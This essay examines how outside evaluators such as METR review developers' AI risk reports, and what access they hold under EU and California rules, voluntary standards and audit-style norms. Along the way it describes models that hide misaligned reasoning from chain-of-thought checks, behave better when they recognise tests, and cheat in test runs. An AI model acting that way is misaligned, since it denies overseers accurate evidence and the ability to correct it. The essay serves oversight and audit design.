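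Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a critical review by an internal team, sample data from its alignment assessments, and evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic chose these documents. METR then sent its own list of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and followed up on five topics of its choosing.

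One of the five follow-ups led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and anyone who checks its reasoning for warning signs will then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer was probably wrong, and it would have gone uncorrected if METR had been limited to the documents Anthropic picked.

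METR had no means of verifying the estimates Anthropic gave it of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To test Anthropic's answers about METR's list of assumptions, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR managed to interview only one person. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

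METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought that Opus 4 might hide misaligned motives without needing to reason about them in writing. It also thought that the auditing games in which teams had uncovered a hidden objective revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or subtler, because the planted behaviours were broad and easily triggered and some auditors had the training data. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

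METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, was quicker than the previous review. METR received the report on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, and finished an updated one on 4 March, a day after Anthropic had revised the report. METR saw a draft of the internal team's review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

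METR again agreed with the main conclusion, though some of its confidence came from Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its main objections were that the model might have recognized Anthropic's tests and behaved better in them, and that the evidence for limits on the model's abilities was thin.

The main support for those limits was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. The figure of 0 out of 16 matched the final answers, but a reader who saw only that figure would have been misled about the original ones. METR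 could make this comparison because Anthropic had published the original answers in its system card.

In response to METR's questions, Anthropic disclosed privately that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This slightly reassured METR about the model's abilities, but made it slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered problems in the other experiments. After Anthropic's revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

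Anthropic could veto publication of this review as a whole, which gave it more control than OpenAI's right to redact. METR attributes the veto right to the arrangement still being a pilot. Anthropic did not use it. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and said it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

METR disagreed more openly in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that if it had seen only the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence,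 including its own tests of the model.

METR also wrote a second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic provided further non-public material for both versions, and METR reused some that it had received for an earlier review.

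| Review | Time METR had | Non-public material | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Over nine weeks | Full report, internal review, sample data, written and spoken answers, one staff interview to check them | Agreed; three significant issues left |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Three weeks | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed; doubted that the tests would catch hidden misalignment |
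| May 2026, automated research | Published 8 May, after the February report | Additional material, some from an earlier review | Agreed with the conclusion but not that the evidence supported it |

METR's two later reviews cover the sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report covers events only up to 15 July, so readers waited 14 and 16 weeks for outside opinions on the situation it describes. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, may request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

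### Whether anyone could check the interpretability evidence

One of the four main claims in the report on Opus 4.6 is that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic based this finding partly on "interpretability investigations", along with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing.

METR agreed with the claim and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it as sufficient. But the non-public material it lists includes no features, dictionaries, activations or results of steering experiments, and none of its comments on the claim concerns interpretability. METR could read what Anthropic had published in the system card, though it does not report testing any of it.

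The claim is also easier to accept than it sounds, because it covers only what the assessment found. METR was uncertain about a separate claim, that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden misaligned goals from such an assessment. That claim depends on how sensitive the methods are, and access to the interpretability tools could have helped METR judge it.

The outside reviews discussed here include no known case in which outsiders chose which features, layers or checkpoints to examine in a closed frontier model, though confidential agreements may have allowed it. In the closest published examples, METR asked Anthropic about a deceptive persona in early versions of Opus 4 and received evidence about it, and Apollo tested early checkpoints that Anthropic had supplied.

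METR could have tested the interpretability investigations further without access to Opus 4.6's weights. While measuring the model's abilities, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs. It could have sent Anthropic those transcripts, unlabelled and mixed with honest ones, and asked how active certain features, chosen by METR, were in each. If the features had been similarly active in both groups, METR would have had a reason to doubt that the investigations could detect that kind of misbehaviour. If their activity had clearly differed between the groups, Anthropic would have had better evidence than any it had selected itself.

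## Reviewers' rights in standards, contracts and law

METR would have needed Anthropic's agreement to run this test. Outside reviewers usually get only the access they negotiate with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the contracts.

Reviewers need five rights most in an interpretability review: to choose the samples, choose the model version, run queries the developer hasn't approved, have enough time, and report what the developer withheld. Developers have publicly promised some of these. A developer can withdraw a public promise with little consequence, but it may have to pay damages or a fine if it breaks a signed contract or a law.

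### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a binding power to demand access to general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may evaluate one on two grounds. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must state a deadline and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

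Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code, but doesn't specify how deep access can go. The European Commission settled much of this in July 2026 with a binding regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Access may now include the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using the model. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

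Suppose the Commission wanted to check the claim that a model has no active feature for deceiving its user. Its expert could run her own conversations, record activations at any layer, suppress a feature and train a second dictionary. The regulation doesn't mention dictionaries, and a developer might argue that its dictionary is a separate network rather than part of the model. But the Commission can specify the tools it needs, and if the company's staff use the dictionary, employee-level access should cover it. The expert's right to old checkpoints is less certain, because the Commission's power applies to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a checkpoint saved halfway through training may not count as that model.

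The Commission can set minimum access speeds. Collecting activations for a billion tokens, enough to train a modest dictionary, takes almost twelve days at 1,000 tokens per second and less than three hours at 100,000. A slow connection could therefore use up most of a review window even if the developer granted every request. The developer must provide access by the deadline, but the access rules set no maximum length for the evaluation.

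The European Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's queries, to protect the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation. Without a record of the queries, the developer can't train its model on them.

The Commission, not the developer, selects the expert through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. It considers any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may only submit reasoned objections if it thinks the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

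All of these powers belong to the Commission, so a reviewer working at a developer's invitation can't invoke them, however little the developer gives her. The appointed experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and Article 92 doesn't require a public report, so an evaluation could lead to a fine without outsiders learning which features or layers the experts examined. However, the Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information, which gives a developer a reason not to submit only its favourable results.

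### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) covers much more of the everyday contact between developers and outside evaluators. According to the Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of developers whose models fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

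Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams "adequate access to the model", including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits ...", as well as chains of thought. (Logits are the scores from which a model derives the probabilities of possible next tokens.) Adequate access also includes the model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model. Appendix 3.5 extends the same access, information and time to independent external evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares outside testing at eight developers, using these two appendices as the standard.

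How much a reviewer can demand depends on what "appropriate" means in the Code. Activations and gradients appear obligatory because they are listed after "including", which introduces a minimum under the Code's glossary. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practices, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret best practices as black-box access with minimal information, the state of the art as grey-box access, and only the "more innovative" standard as white-box access.

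A developer could therefore argue that prompts and answers are enough, at least for a minor update. An interpretability reviewer could reply that they are never suitable for testing a claim about features, since she can't observe a feature without activations. She would probably have the better argument, because the Code ties access to the evaluation method. But she has no quick way under the Code to settle the disagreement before the release.

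The Code is more specific about time. Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests, and "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. The 20-day period is an example, not a fixed minimum. The time must also suit the novelty of the method, which is an argument for longer interpretability reviews.

The Code also bars signatories from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. This should keep a reviewer's prompts private, but it is less clear that the rule covers a record of which layers she examined.

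The Code is weakest on the choice of samples. Evaluators receive training data, test sets and past results "as appropriate", but the appendices don't entitle them to a complete list of what exists. If a developer has trained 60 dictionaries, a reviewer can't use the Code to find out how many there are. The glossary's definition of a model covers the most advanced versions, those with few safeguards and those in wide use, but it doesn't mention earlier checkpoints.

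A signatory can also skip an outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second exemption requires that the new model score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, within a small margin, and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk. But a model can learn to deceive its users without its benchmark scores changing, and a developer won't know about a new deception feature if it hasn't looked for one.

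The Code defines an independent evaluator as one who reaches conclusions free from the developer's control. Under Measure 7.4, a signatory includes available outside reports in the model report it sends the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The same measure lets evaluators control the publication of their findings. An evaluator who needs confidential information must agree to protect it, so the outcome of a dispute over publication is likely to depend on what counts as confidential.

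### California's two laws

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). He signed AB 1405 the same day. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside verification organizations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, describes the bill as a voluntary framework that starts on 1 January. A reviewer therefore can't use it to obtain a dictionary, a checkpoint or an extra week from a developer that declines to take part. It could still help reviewers indirectly, because a state agency will set requirements for the expertise and methods of recognized review organizations. If customers or insurers come to expect a review from one of these organizations, developers will have a reason to accept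 its terms.

AB 1405 is mainly about auditors' conduct. An earlier version, summarized in LegiList's *AB 1405*, restricted when auditors could disclose confidential information and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers on their staff. Confidentiality rules make it easier for a developer to share activations or private transcripts. But if those rules also covered the terms of access, they could stop an auditor from reporting what the developer had refused to provide.

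### Standards and proposals without legal force

Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, lists minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One condition, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For a claim about a model's features, that should mean access to the model's activations.

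An evaluator who adopts AEF-1 also answers questions about the conditions of the work and any conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes one such disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before the release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four days. It noted in its disclosure that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

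Readers of that report can see how rushed the work was and discount it accordingly. But AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it, and developers set the dates, so it could not give SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

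*Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the outside reviews that member companies use or are considering. It is not presented as a standard. It distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, from "robustness" assessments, in which the outsider chooses the methods. It also covers outside experts who help with the developer's internal tests. Developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. According to the report, targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds.

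According to the report, reviewers should notice when a developer uses supportive data selectively or treats an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. But it also recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. These recommendations conflict because a reviewer who receives only what she needs to follow the developer's argument can find a gap in the reasoning, but she would need a full inventory to discover that the developer left out a dictionary.

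National institutes have concentrated on how to run tests. In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of public bodies from nine countries and the EU, completed what UK AISI describes as the network's first best-practice guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software grades, mostly of capabilities. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so a check for deception would fall largely outside it. Some of its advice would still help an interpretability reviewer. The network advises evaluators to state what their tests leave out and to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. A reviewer should make the same comparison when checking an agent that screens feature labels.

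Brundage and colleagues propose much stronger rights for reviewers. They want auditors to define their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of validating approaches the company chose in advance. They also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely more heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

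Stating an assurance level would help readers interpret a favourable result. A reviewer who had checked only 50 features the developer chose would report a low level, even if all their labels were right. The levels are only a proposal, though, and a developer can still commission a review at a low level.

| | Article 92 and the 2026 regulation | EU Code of Practice | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
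|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once the Commission makes a request | Voluntary to sign | Description of industry practice | Proposal |
| Choice of samples | The Commission specifies what it needs | Data and past results "as appropriate", but no full list | Minimum information necessary | Auditors set criteria and can adjust the scope |
| Choice of model version | The model concerned; old checkpoints uncertain | Versions with the fewest safeguards; old checkpoints not mentioned | A representative version; one with less safety training "may potentially be helpful" | Internal as well as public systems |
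| Open-ended querying | Yes, with logging switched off if necessary | Access depends on the method; queries stay private | Yes, if the developer commissions a robustness assessment | Auditors choose their methods |
| Time | The developer must meet a deadline for giving access | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | The developer decides when to involve outsiders | Periodic reviews with continuous monitoring |
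| Reporting what was withheld | Refusing access can lead to a fine; no public report required | Evaluators reach their own conclusions but protect confidential information | Openness about limitations | Reports state the scope and assurance level |

### Promises to embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says the evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. If they could also use the company's interpretability tools, they could choose which features, layers and checkpoints to examine.

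Amodei said outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence", as Reuters reported in October. OpenAI also said that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, and that evaluators should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Agreeing on scope in advance is reasonable for planning, but a reviewer who finds a suspicious feature partway through an interpretability review also needs permission to change the plan.

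The evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, and Anthropic said the details of access and reporting were still being worked out.

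Despite the public promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved, according to one person.

Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until those firms have learned how its models work and established a relationship with it. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over full reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether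 it made major redactions.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company would gain the right to approve the next report if it replaced an experienced evaluator with a new one. A developer has a reasonable case for supervising a new firm more closely, since the firm may misread unfamiliar tools or fail to recognize a trade secret. But a narrower right to correct factual errors and remove agreed secrets would address these risks.

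The parties also discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Observers could reduce the risk of leaks, but the reviewer's queries would no longer be private. The ban would stop evaluators from carrying secrets to a competitor, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on one company. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide. The ban would therefore also leave fewer evaluators available for other reviews.

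A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that valuable trade secrets and information relevant to a model's risk can overlap. Suppose a reviewer reports that a feature at layer 60 of 80 was active in 3% of conversations in which the model misled its user, and in none of those in which it didn't. The layer numbers reveal something about the model's design, and the developer could remove them without changing the conclusion. But readers would need the percentages to judge how reliable the feature is. The two sides would avoid some disputes if they agreed before the review that the developer may redact architectural details but not results.

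Existing voluntary arrangements differ considerably. Tom's Guide reports that METR tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and that its unpaid agreement with Anthropic let the company review and edit METR's summary, while METR approved the final text. The accord six companies signed at the White House on 29 September also includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

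### Redaction statements and audit cards

A reviewer can report a restriction only if her contract allows it. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract treats the terms of access as confidential, the reviewer can't tell readers that she asked for a second dictionary and the developer refused. The contract therefore needs an exception that lets her describe in general terms what she requested and did not get.

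A redaction statement, such as the one in the report on the Hugging Face attack, is narrower because it covers only text that the reviewer wrote and the developer removed. The investigators could truthfully have made the same statement after their first visit, when they were still missing most of the relevant activity.

A reviewer needs a fuller record to show what she never received. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", which record who carried out an evaluation, what it covered, which methods and access the evaluators had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review it. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined omitted important parts of this information.

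For an interpretability review, the card could state that the inventory listed 60 dictionaries, that the reviewer examined two, and that the developer chose both. It could also give the hash of the checkpoint, the date on which the last artifact arrived, and each refused request with the developer's reason. The card would take an hour or two to fill in if the reviewer kept a log as she worked. Readers would still have to decide how far the restrictions weakened the conclusion, and most of them can't judge that.

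### The rule for financial auditors

Financial auditors have to make that judgement themselves. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must modify her opinion. If undetected errors could be significant but limited to part of the accounts, she gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for" that part. If they could be both significant and pervasive, she gives no opinion, which auditors call a disclaimer.

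The table applies the rule to a developer's claim about the accuracy of its feature labels. The example concerns missing evidence, though auditors can also qualify an opinion because they found a limited error.

| Opinion | Auditor's situation | Possible wording in an interpretability review |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Enough evidence, which supports the claim | "We drew the features ourselves, and the results support the developer's figure." |
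| Qualified | A limited part of the evidence is missing | "Except for one dictionary that the developer withheld, the results support the figure." |
| Disclaimer | The missing evidence could affect the whole conclusion | "The developer chose every feature we saw. We give no opinion on the others." |
| Adverse | Enough evidence, which contradicts the claim | "We drew the features ourselves and found far fewer correct labels than the developer reported." |

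The rule is much stricter for claims of absence. Withheld features only widen the range the reviewer reports for label accuracy, but a single feature can falsify a claim of absence, and it could be in any part she didn't see. She should therefore decline to give an opinion on the full claim, or ask the developer to narrow it to the layers and dictionaries she could test.

If management imposes a serious restriction during an audit, the auditor must ask for its removal before she writes her opinion. If management refuses, she must inform the people who oversee the company, usually the board, and look for other ways to obtain the evidence. If there are none and the effects could be pervasive, she must withdraw where that is practical and legal, and otherwise issue a disclaimer of opinion. An interpretability reviewer who couldn't see the developer's dictionary could similarly report the refusal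 to the board's safety committee and ask for activations to train her own. If the developer also refused those, she would have to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

In interpretability reviews, many restrictions are already in the agreement when the work begins. Under auditing standards, an auditor should generally not accept an audit if the proposed terms contain a restriction that would force her to disclaim an opinion, unless the law requires the audit.

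Reviewers might object that developers could respond by inviting nobody, and the public would then learn nothing. For this situation, accountants have a second kind of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out a fixed list of checks and report the results without an overall opinion. An interpretability reviewer could accept a narrow assignment on the same basis. She could report that she had checked 50 features the developer selected and found their labels accurate, but neither she nor the developer could call this a review of the model's honesty.

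### When the developer can choose another reviewer

The rule also has a weakness that better wording can't fix, because a developer that commissions an interpretability review voluntarily can end it and find another reviewer. By contrast, a financial auditor's refusal to give an opinion is a serious problem for a listed company, because the law requires audited accounts and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally does not accept a disclaimer of opinion or an opinion qualified because of missing evidence.

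Suppose a model does deceive its users, and each reviewer working with limited access has a 20% chance of missing this. If five reviewers make independent judgements, the chance that at least one of them clears the model is

$$1-0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

The developer could publish the favourable review and leave out the other four. If all five reviewers received the same selected evidence, the true figure could be much lower, closer to 20%, as with the 60 dictionaries. But that evidence would already be misleading every reviewer in the same way.

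A developer can choose among reviewers by their terms before there are any findings. If nine reviewers insist on drawing their own samples and a tenth does not, the developer can hire the tenth. An open letter or AEF-1 can raise the minimum terms only if enough capable reviewers refuse work below them, and refusing is difficult for organizations that depend on developers for access.

Financial regulators make it harder to change auditors quietly. A company listed in the United States must normally disclose a change within four business days, along with any recent disagreement over the scope of the audit. The former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Similarly, a contract for an interpretability review could say that if the developer ends the review early, the reviewer may publish a short statement of what she requested but did not receive.

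This doesn't cover reviewers who never reached an agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A registry of auditors such as California's lets readers check who carried out a review, but they would also need a public register that lists each review before the reviewer sees any results. Then a developer that started five reviews and published one would have to explain the other four.
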